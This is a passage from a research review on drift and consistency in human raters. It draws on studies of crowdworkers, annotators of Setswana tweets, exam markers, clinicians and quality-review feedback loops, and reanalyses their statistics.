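*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 crowdworkers. Each saw ten tables from company reports, along with a greenhouse gas figure for each table that the researchers had prepared but presented as extracted by an AI. The first three figures were all correct for one randomly chosen group and all wrong for the other. Everyone then checked the same seven figures in random order, four of them wrong.

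The first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on how people judged the other seven. The groups were about equally accurate, and they missed errors and wrongly rejected correct suggestions about equally often. People who started with three errors rejected slightly more correct suggestions, but this difference may be due to chance. The experiment found a statistically significant two-point difference in accuracy between two other groups, so a large effect of first impressions is unlikely.

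Beck and colleagues offer two explanations. People may already have had firm opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change, or they may have checked each suggestion afresh. The first explanation has some support. About half the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and the more sceptical of them caught more errors.

Many people may also never have noticed the early errors, which would have given them no reason to distrust later figures. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and they caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules, compared with 82% of simple misprints. They could also look up the correct answer in the table, which left less room for their threshold to shift than if they had been judging relevance or rudeness.

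### When a passing pull becomes lasting drift

The effect of a single item fades quickly. If each score depends on the one before it with a coefficient of 0.044, a translation that scores well above average raises the next score by 4.4% of the difference, and the score after that by only 0.2%. When items are in random order, a given item is about equally likely to follow a good item or a bad one, so these shifts also tend to cancel out in a weekly average.

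The pulls from recent items don't cancel out if the mix of items changes for a long time. Suppose a project sends its raters random comments in week one, but mostly comments that a computer has flagged as probably harmful by week eight. If the raters' threshold moves as much as it did in Roegiest and Cormack's study, they will call the same set of borderline comments harmful 54% of the time in week one and 42% in week eight. A supervisor would see raters becoming more lenient. They really would be labeling the same comments differently, but the change should reverse when the old mix returns.

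Sorting a batch by topic or difficulty can do the same on a smaller scale, because it creates long runs of similar items. Random order can also produce such runs by chance. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) includes an account from a rater who scored randomly ordered texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective) and rescored some of them four months later. After rescoring, the rater felt that, following several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts as more objective.

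Early items could have a more lasting effect if a rater keeps the threshold she formed on them, but the evidence on this is thin. Among the good translation workers, the influence of the previous score fell by two-thirds within 100 sentences, which suggests that their use of the scale settled quickly, though not necessarily correctly. In the interviews, the influence of the previous candidate also faded during a sequence, but experience from earlier sequences didn't reduce it. If labelling works the same way, the first items of every session matter, including those after a long break.

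Scholer and colleagues recommend showing people documents of several relevance levels early. A project could go further and open each session with a few items from across the range. This would also make sense with an easy-first order, in which the opening items may all be unusually clear.

A project could test how long raters keep an early threshold by randomly assigning them to start on either mild or severe comments, then giving both groups the same mixture for several weeks. A few borderline comments hidden in each day's work would show whether the groups still differed. A difference that disappeared within an hour would mean the opening items had only a brief effect, while one that lasted a month would mean they had changed the raters' standards.

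## Do raters change over weeks, months and years?

Large labelling projects can last for months, and a few people often do most of the work. If those people slowly change their standards or stop trying, most of the labels are affected. The biggest study found almost no change in accuracy over months of work. A much smaller study, of three students labelling tweets, found that agreement fell sharply in ten weeks. Studies of examiners, a few of which cover a decade or more, give mixed results.

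### Nine million labels

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million pieces of work from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for small online jobs. Some workers described parts of pictures, some wrote and answered questions about pictures, and others checked whether such questions and answers were right. The jobs ran for three to nine months, and the busiest 1% of those describing pictures each put in about 45 eight-hour days.

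The researchers looked for change among people who had completed at least 100 tasks, each of which took three or four minutes.

| Job | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
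| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

The group averages hardly moved, and the last column shows that most individuals changed little too, although a few changed a lot. Among those describing pictures, the changes had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, much larger than the average change. Checkers also took about 25% less time per item, down from 4.5 seconds to 3.4.

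A worker's first few tasks predicted her later accuracy well. Hata and colleagues took people who had completed at least 200 question-writing tasks and used their accuracy on the first five to predict their accuracy on the last tenth. The predictions were off by 3.4 points on average, compared with 6.9 points if they predicted the group's average for everyone. Five tasks contain only 70 questions, so even a worker steady at 88% would show a gap of 3 to 3.5 points between her first five tasks and her last tenth by chance alone. Most of these workers can therefore hardly have changed.

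A worker can become repetitive without becoming less accurate. "The photo was taken outdoors," for example, is true of many pictures. To measure repetition, the researchers calculated the share of two-word sequences that were distinct across a worker's consecutive tasks. The share fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. These declines are small, but the researchers classed about 7% of the people describing pictures and 2% of the question writers as satisficing, because they kept writing much the same thing. A rater who only clicks on labels leaves no wording to examine, so the same loss of effort would be harder to see.

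Other workers judged accuracy, and a description counted as correct if a majority of these checkers accepted it. Their standard seems to have held steady. When three new workers rechecked 15,000 items six months later, their majority decision matched the original one 99.3% of the time, so the checkers are unlikely to have all drifted together. But such high agreement also means that very few items were borderline, so a change in how strict the checkers were would have been hard to see.

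The measure probably understates change in the checkers themselves, because the majority of three apparently included each checker's own vote. If all three checkers were right 86% of the time, each would agree with the majority 88% of the time, which matches the observed rate. If one checker's accuracy then fell 10 points to 76%, her agreement with the majority would fall only 7 points, to 81%.

The results also apply only to people who stayed. The 100-task minimum kept a quarter of the people describing pictures, 6% of the question writers and 5% of the checkers. These people did between 66% and 95% of the work, so they matter most to anyone using the data. But they could stop whenever they were bored, so attrition may have hidden some decline. An employee with a daily quota can't leave so easily, and the study provides little evidence about how her work would change.

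### Raising the pass mark

Perhaps the workers' accuracy was steady because they were aiming for the lowest quality that would get them paid, and that level didn't change. Hata and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,134 new workers. Each task contained 58 descriptions to check, three of which were gold items. The software scored each worker on the last 30 gold items and generally rejected their work if the score fell below a threshold, which was 96% for some workers and 70% for others. Only some workers could see their score and the threshold.

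Workers with the lenient threshold could get more than a quarter of the gold items wrong and still be paid, but they got about 93.5% right. Those with the strict threshold got 94.2% right if they couldn't see it and 95.2% if they could. The differences were not statistically significant. The strict threshold mainly affected whether workers stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see it, 200 stopped once their score dropped below it, while almost everyone who could see the lenient threshold carried on even after falling below it.

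So the workers didn't seem to lower their effort to the minimum. But the gold items were deliberately obvious, such as "a very tall sailboat" beside a picture of a woman in a white dress. Someone paying little attention could get most of these right while doing poorly on harder items. The average worker also completed only about ten tasks, or 40 minutes of work, so the experiment tested a possible reason for long-term stability but not over a long period. The experiment suggests that a project with strict checks can keep its quality steady through attrition, even if no individual worker improves.

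### Three students and a falling kappa

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of decline. Three university students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language that all three spoke natively. They labelled each tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After practising on 65 tweets, they worked through seven batches of about 500 between mid-March and late May.

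Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa assumes that two raters would match on a fifth of the tweets by chance, so a pair of students gave the same label 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. The biggest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

Working too fast doesn't explain the decline in agreement. The students did speed up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch. But they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement did not fall, and agreement fell most after their pace had levelled off. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

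Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that the students had begun to label without much thought. On average, a student gave the same label 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row during training and 1.7 to 1.9 times in the last two batches. Two of the three students also had more runs of five or more identical labels.

Longer runs of the same label can have other causes. In the finished dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. A careful rater who saw tweets in those proportions in random order would have an average run of 1.6 tweets. With 7% positive, 33% negative and 60% neutral, the average would be 1.9. The later batches may therefore just have contained more neutral tweets, or a student may have started to call doubtful tweets neutral, which would be drift but not necessarily carelessness. Comparing each student's share of neutral labels with the other two students' shares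 in each batch would help to separate these explanations.

The size of the time gap between the students' labels mattered more than anything else the researchers measured.

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people who label a tweet at the same time are likely to have similar energy levels and to interpret borderline cases the same way, because no sessions in between have shifted their criteria. That might explain a small difference, but a kappa of 0.98 means that pairs of students agreed on more than 98% of these tweets. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, a rater doing a similar task matched her own labels only 69% of the time after two weeks, although those texts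 were unusually contentious.

The students may have been working together. For 901 tweets the gap was less than a minute, so they must have kept pace with each other for long stretches. Only 120 tweets had a gap of between one minute and an hour, whereas three people who happened to label on the same afternoon would often reach a given tweet ten or thirty minutes apart. The researchers describe the labelling as independent, and nobody could see the others' labels in the software, but the students could still have discussed the tweets if they were in the same room.

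The time gap also varied with the date, averaging less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. Anything else that got worse between March and May, such as the students' memory of their training, would therefore make widely spaced labels look worse.

If the students did work together at first and separately later, agreement could have fallen sharply without any of them changing how they judged tweets. For example, if kappa were always 0.98 for tweets they labelled together and 0.65 for tweets they labelled days apart, a batch with 82% of the tweets labelled together would have a kappa of 0.92, like the first batch. A batch labelled entirely apart would have a kappa of 0.65, slightly above the last one. The later figure would then be closer to how well the students had agreed all along.

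Even a real decline in agreement would not by itself show who had changed. If only one student had drifted, her agreement with each of the other two would have fallen, while their agreement with each other would have stayed the same. If agreement fell equally for every pair, all three might have changed in different ways, or the tweets might have become harder to label. The researchers found that agreement hardly depended on a tweet's length or on how confidently a computer identified it as Setswana. But tweets can be hard to label for other reasons, such as irony, and most of the disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Asking each student in May to relabel 100 tweets from the first batch would have tested directly whether their standards had changed.

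University life may also have contributed. The fifth batch coincided with a period of tests and deadlines. The seventh took a month, and two students finished it just before the university suspended non-academic activities. Such pressure could make people less careful and less likely to work at the same time as each other.

### Examiners over a week

In examinations, the Rasch models described earlier can estimate how severe each examiner is. Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 trained examiners who spent seven days marking children's writing. Scripts from the first day were marked again at the end. Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of research on marking reports that ten of the 16 had a significantly different severity on the last day. Nine became harsher and one more lenient, according to *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013). Because the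 study compared the work of more than 8,000 pupils, quite small changes could be statistically significant. But if examiners did become harsher over the week, a pupil's mark depended partly on the day an examiner read her work.

Other marking exercises show no such trend. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found no common drift in severity among markers of England's national curriculum tests, but individual markers varied a lot over time, according to a summary by Baird and colleagues. In their own study, Baird and colleagues found no sign that markers of geography and psychology papers changed during the marking period.

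*Changes in the severity of marking* (2009) compares markers of English writing tests with a panel of experts over five quality checks. On the shorter of two writing tasks, new markers began about 0.9 marks harsher than the panel and were half a mark more lenient by the fifth check. Experienced markers began 0.4 marks harsher than the panel and moved a quarter of a mark closer to it. Both groups knew which scripts were used for the checks and that they could lose the job, so they may have marked those scripts more carefully than the rest.

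### Examiners over several years

A British examination for hospital doctors provides some of the best evidence on whether a harsh examiner stays harsh. Two examiners watch each candidate examine or talk to a patient, then give marks without conferring. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) analysed 142,030 marks by 1,259 examiners from nine sittings between 2001 and 2004. The examiners' severity had a standard deviation of 0.33 logits. A candidate with an even chance of getting the higher of two marks from an average examiner would have a 42% chance with an examiner one standard deviation harsher.

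The researchers estimated each examiner's severity separately for the first four sittings and the last five. For the 157 examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, the two estimates correlated at 0.60. The correlation was lower for examiners who had seen fewer candidates, falling to 0.13 for the least busy, whose severity is hard to estimate. Between the first three sittings and the last three, which were at least a year later, the correlation for the busiest group was 0.40.

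McManus and colleagues' figures suggest that examiners' severity is only partly stable over a year or two, although the researchers conclude that it is stable within the limits of measurement. The reliability of the estimates was 0.63 in the early sittings and 0.61 in the late ones. If no examiner had changed, the correlation between the two should have been about √(0.63 × 0.61), or 0.62. The observed correlation of 0.40 is well below that, as is the 0.44 for the 309 examiners who had seen 100 to 199 candidates. Dividing 0.40 by 0.62 gives an estimated correlation of 0.65 between examiners' true early and late severities. An examiner who was 0.33 logits harsher than average at first would then be about 0.2 logits harsher a year or more later. The true stability may be greater if the model overstates how reliable its estimates are, as the researchers say is likely. Like other measures that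 compare examiners with each other, the correlation can't detect a change they all share.

Results from other examinations vary. Across three years, Baird and colleagues found that geography markers' severity in one year correlated moderately with their severity in another, but they found no statistically significant correlations in psychology. They point out that the markers differed little in severity. When differences are that small, random errors can easily change the markers' order. Meadows and Billington describe a study of judges who mostly kept their own level of leniency over ten years, despite retraining before each session. They also describe a spoken English test whose raters changed significantly over 20 months, and an oral examination in which about a fifth of the raters changed a great deal between years.

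The least encouraging result in their review comes from California, where researchers hid two essays in a very large pile and had the same readers score them a year apart on a six-point scale. Only 20% of the second scores matched the first, and 58% were within one point. Picking both scores at random would give 17% and 44%. Two essays are far too few to represent a whole exam, and the figures don't show whether scores rose or fell, so the readers may have been inconsistent all along without drifting.

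### Clinicians after three years

*Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* (Barwick, Urajnik and Moore, 2012) followed 455 mental health workers in Ontario for up to three years. The workers use a scale called CAFAS to rate how badly a child's problems affect life at home, at school and elsewhere. To qualify, they rate ten written cases and must match the experts' scores closely. The researchers gave them ten more cases after one year and again after three.

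The workers' total scores correlated with the experts' at about 0.99 on average at the start, and still at between 0.98 and 0.99 after three years. Some individual scales varied more. Among the 315 people taught by outside trainers, the correlation for behaviour towards others fell from 0.953 to 0.885 after a year, then recovered to 0.945. Since it recovered, the fall could have come from harder cases in the second test rather than from drift in the raters.

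These figures may overstate how steady the raters were in their daily work. The cases came from training material, and everyone knew they were taking a test. Barwick and colleagues cite earlier research in which reliability was 0.90 for written cases but 0.66 for real ones. By the third year, 122 of the 315 had dropped out, as had 108 of the 140 people trained by coworkers.

Correlation is also the wrong measure for a change in severity. Each CAFAS scale is scored 0, 10, 20 or 30. Suppose the experts give three children 0, 10 and 20, and a clinician gives them 10, 20 and 30. She has rated every child one step too severely, but her correlation with the experts is a perfect 1. She would fail the requirement to match most of the experts' scores exactly, but the published correlations would not reveal her error.

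### Which raters stay steady?

Raters seem to change least on tasks with clear answers. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that scorers of school tests were fairly stable in mathematics from one administration to the next. On short answers in English, they became slightly harsher. On essays, they became slightly harsher about some qualities of the writing and moderately more lenient about others. Workers on the Mechanical Turk picture-checking jobs, which also had clear answers, hardly changed. By contrast, the Setswana students disagreed mostly about a boundary that the guidelines couldn't define sharply.

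Expertise probably also helps raters stay consistent. In a study that Meadows and Billington describe, experts, enthusiasts and novices judged school drama performances over a month. The enthusiasts' severity changed nearly twice as much as the experts', and the novices' changed nearly twice as much as the enthusiasts'. The new markers of English writing also shifted twice as much as the experienced ones, but they moved towards the experts' marks, so beginners may change partly because they are learning.

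The link between experience and harshness differs between studies. In the doctors' examination, people who had examined more candidates were very slightly harsher, perhaps because harsh examiners volunteer more often. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou studied 104 raters of a Finnish speaking test from 2009 to 2019 and found that raters became slightly more lenient with experience. Raters who skipped rating sessions were more likely to be inconsistent.

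Keeping the same group of raters together may matter as much as the individuals in it. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, so one year's figures did not predict the next year's well. They were more stable when the same raters returned, and less stable after newcomers had replaced many of them. Raters who work together may well keep each other to a common standard. But if the study measured severity relative to the rest of the group, some of the instability may only reflect changes in the group's membership.

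Drift in individual raters often has little effect on the final results of an examination. In the school tests that Measurement Incorporated describes, its cumulative effect was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. A labelling project can't rely as much on raters' opposite changes cancelling out, because a few people may do most of the work. On the Mechanical Turk jobs, the busiest fifth of the workers did about 90% of it.

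## What does feedback from quality reviewers do to a rater's standard?

Quality reviewers change a rater's judgments on purpose, unlike practice, tiredness and recent items. In experiments, new raters have usually scored better after feedback. Experienced examiners who learned how harsh they were did not clearly change. Effective feedback is also risky, because raters who follow a reviewer closely will keep following if the reviewer's standard changes.

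### From training to removal

A typical review loop starts before a rater labels anything that counts. She reads the guidelines, practises on examples and then takes a qualifying test. ETS, the American organisation behind the TOEFL, points out that even people who know a subject need training in how to score a particular test. They learn to apply a rubric, a document that describes the performance each score requires. The form of the training may not matter much. In *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*, Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers compared three ways of training essay raters. Online training was much faster, and the groups did not clearly differ in how many raters qualified or how well they scored.

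Once the rater qualifies, the project mixes gold items into her work, and a reviewer checks a sample of the rest, corrects some labels and explains why. If she keeps making too many errors, the project retrains her or removes her. After rating ends, the project can still adjust scores statistically. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes this as the last of three opportunities to limit the damage from inaccurate raters.

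The qualifying test and the removal of raters only determine who does the labeling. Corrections can change a rater's standard, but she may not get many. If a reviewer checks 100 of her 2,000 labels and disagrees with 10% of those, she gets ten corrections. If one comment in a hundred contains a veiled threat, the sample will include about one such comment.

A rater can also draw different lessons from the same correction. Suppose she labels "I know where you park" harmless, and the reviewer changes it to harmful. She may learn only that this comment is harmful, which won't help her label others. She may learn that veiled threats count as harmful, which is what the reviewer meant. Or she may decide that she has been too lenient and start flagging mild insults too, which would replace one kind of error with another.

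### Weekly corrections from an expert

Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) followed a loop of this kind week by week in *Annotating the Annotators*. The raters looked in memes for 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear. Two raters labelled each meme separately, then agreed on final labels with a third person, the consolidator. Each week an expert in argumentation relabelled 100 finished memes, counted the team's errors and discussed them with the team. The larger of two teams labelled 9,000 memes, and the expert checked 1,360 of them.

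| Type of error | What happened | Number | Trend under weekly feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The expert found a technique that the team had not labelled | 1,102 | Stayed common throughout |
| Incorrect | The team labelled a technique that the expert thought was absent | 706 | Mostly low, with short peaks |
| Substituted | Both marked the same words but named different techniques | 193 | None reported |

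Incorrect labels for a few techniques rose sharply in weeks 3 and 7 and fell quickly after the feedback. Missed labels fell less, and the team kept overlooking common techniques such as emotionally loaded language. Bassi and colleagues suggest that incorrect labels come from misunderstanding a definition, which an expert can explain, while missed labels come from problems such as overload and wandering attention. Alternatively, the corrections may have made the raters cautious. A rater who marks a technique only when she is sure will make fewer incorrect labels but miss more techniques.

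The evidence that feedback caused the improvement is weaker. The larger team's errors in weeks 2 to 13 differed significantly from those in week 1, before any feedback, but the study had no control group, so the difference could be due to practice. Peaks in errors also tend to fall without any intervention. If one week's memes happen to include many borderline cases of one technique, incorrect labels will rise that week and fall the next, regardless of the expert's feedback.

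Across the weeks, agreement between the raters had only a low correlation with how well their labels matched the expert's, and the correlation was not statistically significant. With about 13 weekly figures, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.55 to be significant, so there could still be a moderate link. Individual raters' labels matched the expert's poorly, with a kappa of 0.13 to 0.38 depending on the week. After the meeting with the consolidator, the kappa for the final labels was 0.46 to 0.61. Discussion probably helped, though combining two people's lists would also catch some techniques that one of them had missed.

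### When should the expert step in?

Expert time is expensive, so Bassi and colleagues built a model to decide how long a team should work alone between reviews. The team makes N decisions, each wrong with probability p, and each error costs c. The expert then checks M more decisions for a fee d and finds Z errors. The team learns from them, and its error rate falls to

p′ = p / (1 + bZ)

where b measures how much each discussed error teaches. The expected cost of the whole job is

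T(p) = cpN + a^N (d + a·E[T(p′)])

The first term is the cost of errors the team makes working alone. The bracket contains the expert's fee and the expected cost of everything that follows, and *a*, a number just below 1, gives later costs less weight. The model sets *N* to minimize *T(p)*, then recalculates *N* with the new error rate after each review.

In their example, an error costs 5, a review costs 150 and covers 362 decisions, and b is 0.00046. A team that gets 80% of its decisions wrong should see the expert after 294 decisions, or about 80 memes. The expert would find about 290 errors, and the team's error rate would fall to about 71%. If the team's error rate were 20%, the expert would find only about 72 errors to discuss, and the rate would fall to just over 19%. Bassi and colleagues estimate that the model's schedule would have cost 4,716, compared with 5,469 for their fixed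 schedule, a saving of 14%. They warn against taking this comparison literally, because they did not run the project both ways.

The model also assumes that a team never gets worse. The real error rate fell overall but jumped at the 7th and 11th reviews, so a schedule that assumes steady learning could leave the team without review just as its errors increase. The model also assumes that the expert is always right, but in the study colleagues had checked only some of the expert's labels, and only informally.

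### Telling examiners how harsh they are

The persuasion expert showed raters particular mistakes, but a reviewer can instead tell raters how severe they are overall and let them adjust. Sturman, Ostini and colleagues (2017) tried this in *"On the same page"?* with 16 general practitioners (GPs) who examined medical students in Queensland. The GPs watched students deal with standardised patients and rated them from 1 to 7, with 4 as the pass mark. Each GP then received a summary of 18 months of ratings by all the examiners, with a code that identified only their own. The summary gave averages and ranges for each examiner and highlighted significant differences between examiners.

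The examiners rated the feedback's usefulness at 4.3 out of 5, but about half planned no changes. One relatively harsh examiner wrote, "I doubt that I will change my examining practice." Another wondered whether more uniform marking would be any more valid.

On diagnostic cases, the harsher examiners' average rating rose by a statistically significant 0.37 points, and the more lenient examiners' average fell by 0.18, which was not significant. On cases about managing a patient's treatment, neither group changed significantly. It is doubtful that feedback caused even the one significant change, because an examiner who happens to see weak students in one exam will look harsh, then closer to average in the next, without rating any differently. When Sturman and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of the cases, they found no effect of feedback.

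But this null result is also weak. Only eight examiners worked both before and after the feedback. The published statistics imply that the analysis estimated four effects from eight examiners for diagnostic cases, and five effects from seven examiners for the others, so it could hardly have detected a real change. The study therefore gives no good evidence that the feedback worked or that such feedback can't work.

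Sturman and colleagues also conclude that the GPs became worse at judging their own severity. Each GP marked their severity on a line from 1 (very lenient) to 10 (very stringent), and the researchers correlated these self-ratings with the average ratings the GPs had given students. The correlations for the two types of case were 0.29 and 0.67 before the feedback, and −0.52 and −0.80 after it.

Stringent examiners give low ratings, so accurate self-assessment should produce a negative correlation. Taken literally, these figures mean that the GPs became better at judging themselves. The abstract calls the first two figures correlations with "measured severity", so the researchers may have reversed one of the scales, in which case their conclusion stands. Until that is clear, the study is poor evidence that feedback damages self-assessment.

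### Why do studies of feedback disagree?

Experiments with beginners have had better results. In *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, Huang and Chen (2022) randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to receive feedback once, twice or not at all. Raters in both feedback groups ended up differing less in severity than those in the control group. Those who received feedback twice also had less misfit than those who received it once, meaning their scores were closer to a Rasch model's predictions.

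It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. The group that received feedback twice kept its improvement in severity, while the group that received it once kept its improvement in misfit. If a second round simply made the improvements last longer, the group that received feedback twice should have kept both.

In *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, Attali (2020) tested feedback given right after a rater scores a response. In two experiments, newly trained raters saw the correct score and the reasons for it on about a quarter of the responses they marked. They became more accurate than raters who received no feedback. A form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses worked at least as well as a written explanation. Other raters supplied the correct scores and reasons, which makes the method cheap but also means that newcomers learn whatever standard those raters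 hold.

The GPs had more experience than Attali's raters and received much less specific feedback. A GP who learns that her average is half a point below her colleagues' doesn't know which students she marked too harshly. She could add half a point to every score or reconsider how she treats a poor physical examination, and only the second might improve her judgment. Attali's raters could have improved because they were less experienced or because their feedback was more specific. A trial could separate these explanations by giving explained corrections to some experienced and some new raters, and only averages to the rest.

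Some separate evidence suggests that experience matters. Bijani, Hashempour and colleagues (2022) had 20 raters score spoken answers from 300 people in three phases. Training and feedback reduced the differences in severity between raters, but experienced raters benefited less, and the effects seemed likely to fade without further training. Because the programme combined training with feedback, we can't tell how much the feedback contributed. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment* makes the same criticism of earlier programmes for teachers, which mixed example texts, discussion and accuracy feedback without a comparison group that only practised.

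Choosing a comparison group can also be difficult. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports a randomised trial in which reviewers who received reports on their own scoring agreed with each other no better than reviewers who received a general report. Both groups received feedback, so the trial shows only that personalising it did not help, at least with reports this simple.

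Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods of the Golden State Examination, a Californian school test. Meanwhile, they sent feedback on drift to the table leaders, who each supervised a group of raters and explained the feedback to them. The raters drifted towards the average severity. But the planned comparison with a control condition failed, probably because what the table leaders learned from the feedback also affected how they dealt with the control raters.

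The movement towards the average therefore can't be credited to the feedback. Raters who talk to the same leaders may converge even without it. Some of the movement could also be chance, since a rater who looks extreme in the first period will usually look less extreme in the second. Researchers can test for chance by checking whether the spread of severities shrinks across the whole group. Chance alone would move the extreme raters inwards and others outwards, leaving the spread about the same.

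When feedback doesn't work, a project can adjust the rater's scores instead. This makes sense if her severity is steady. On the Test of German as a Foreign Language, Eckes found that raters differed strongly in severity but were each fairly consistent in their overall ratings. Adjustment can backfire if a rater's severity drifts. If an examiner was half a point too harsh last year but has since moved to the average, adding half a point to her scores would now make them too generous. Sturman and colleagues advise caution about such adjustments because their examiners' average ratings had shifted a good deal before anyone gave them feedback.

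### When the reviewer drifts

Even effective feedback only brings a rater closer to the reviewer. In an invented example, a new rater is 0.8 logits more lenient than her reviewer, and each round of corrections halves the gap. If the reviewer's standard doesn't change, the gap falls to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1 logits. For a comment that the reviewer has a 50% chance of calling harmful, the rater's chance of calling it harmful rises from 31% before feedback to 48% after three rounds.

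Now suppose each round the reviewer becomes 0.05 logits more severe, and the rater closes half the gap to the reviewer's new standard. The table shows each person's severity in logits, measured from the reviewer's original standard, and their chance of calling the same comment harmful.

| Round | Reviewer's severity | Rater's severity | Gap | Reviewer's chance | Rater's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
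| Start | 0.00 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.38 | 0.43 | 51% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 54% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 62% | 61% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 73% | 72% |

After 20 rounds, the rater and the reviewer judge the comment almost identically, but both are about one logit more severe than the reviewer was at the start. Every report on the rater would show that she had learned the standard and kept to it. If the same reviewer corrects the whole team, everyone's standard shifts together, and adding raters doesn't correct the shift.

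No study described here has measured a reviewer drifting like this, and the result depends on the reviewer always moving in the same direction. If each step of 0.05 logits were equally likely to go either way, the reviewer would typically end up only about 0.2 logits from the original standard after 20 rounds. The job itself could push a reviewer steadily in one direction. For example, a reviewer who sees mainly the comments that raters found difficult may gradually develop stricter rules for those comments.

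A project would struggle to notice such a change as it happened. In Uto's simulations, the typical error in estimating one day's severity was at least 0.24 logits, almost five times the reviewer's shift in a round. Obvious gold items wouldn't help much either, since a change in severity hardly affects clear cases. Borderline gold items won't reveal the change if the reviewer updates the gold labels, because those labels will shift with the reviewer's standard.

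Testing companies use a check called trend scoring, in which raters rescore responses from an earlier occasion. Donoghue and Sgammato describe it as a way to monitor raters, but a labelling project could apply it to reviewers. The project could hide 100 borderline comments that a reviewer judged in the first month among the reviewer's current work. If the reviewer called 50 of them harmful in the first month and 73 now, that would show that the reviewer's standard had moved, even if every rater agreed with the reviewer.

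### Learning what the reviewer wants

A rater whose pay or job depends on a reviewer has a reason to learn what the reviewer will accept, whether or not she thinks it is right. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang studied this in commercial image labelling in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). They spent several weeks at two companies and did 24 interviews, some with managers and engineers elsewhere. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, many from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The company in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, and usually paid them per picture.

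People at both companies told the researchers much the same thing, that quality meant doing what the client expects. In Buenos Aires, a rater who was unsure about a case asked a reviewer, who could pass the question to a team leader, then to a quality analyst, and finally to the client. Raters at both companies settled doubts this way more often than by discussing them with each other. One reviewer had been certain of her interpretation on an earlier project, but when the client rejected it, she concluded, "I had been wrong all along."

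The client's view mattered even when the client had given no instructions. When one team had to invent its own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station, its quality analyst explained, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." *Wisdom for the Crowd* (Miceli and Posada, 2021) extends the argument to the task instructions that Argentinian and Venezuelan raters follow, which can shape a label before any reviewer sees it.

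Fieldwork by Miceli and colleagues suggests that some raters were trying to predict someone else's judgment, but it can't show how far any rater's standard moved because the researchers did not measure labels over time. When raters try to predict a reviewer's judgment, their labels can match because they made the same guess about the reviewer's opinion. For example, five raters might each think a comment is harmless but label it harmful to protect their pay, because they expect the reviewer to call it harmful.

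A project could measure how much raters label to suit their reviewer by comparing labels they expect the reviewer to check with similar labels they know nobody will check. It could also look at what happens when the reviewer changes. If raters' labels shift within days of a new reviewer's arrival and the guidelines haven't changed, the raters were probably following the reviewer more than the guidelines.

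Pressure doesn't always change raters' judgments much. On Mechanical Turk, a strict acceptance threshold mainly affected which workers stayed. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, a study based on interviews with and observation of freelance and outsourced workers, found that their own perspectives on identity still influenced their decisions. When the client's instructions did not address those perspectives, the results could include social biases. Review may therefore standardise the cases that reviewers think to discuss and leave raters' own standards in place for the rest.

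The obvious reply to Miceli and colleagues is that the project is paying for a common standard. In another job at the Sofia company, raters outlined damage on photographs of cars, apparently for an app that would process insurance reports. If one rater outlines the scratch and another outlines the whole door, the data are of little use, even if both sincerely believe they are right. When raters' labels were visibly inconsistent, the project manager called them into the office for "alignment meetings". Many of the workers also wanted clear rules and found their jobs harder without them. Miceli and colleagues say that standardisation isn't harmful in itself, but object to standards that serve only profit.

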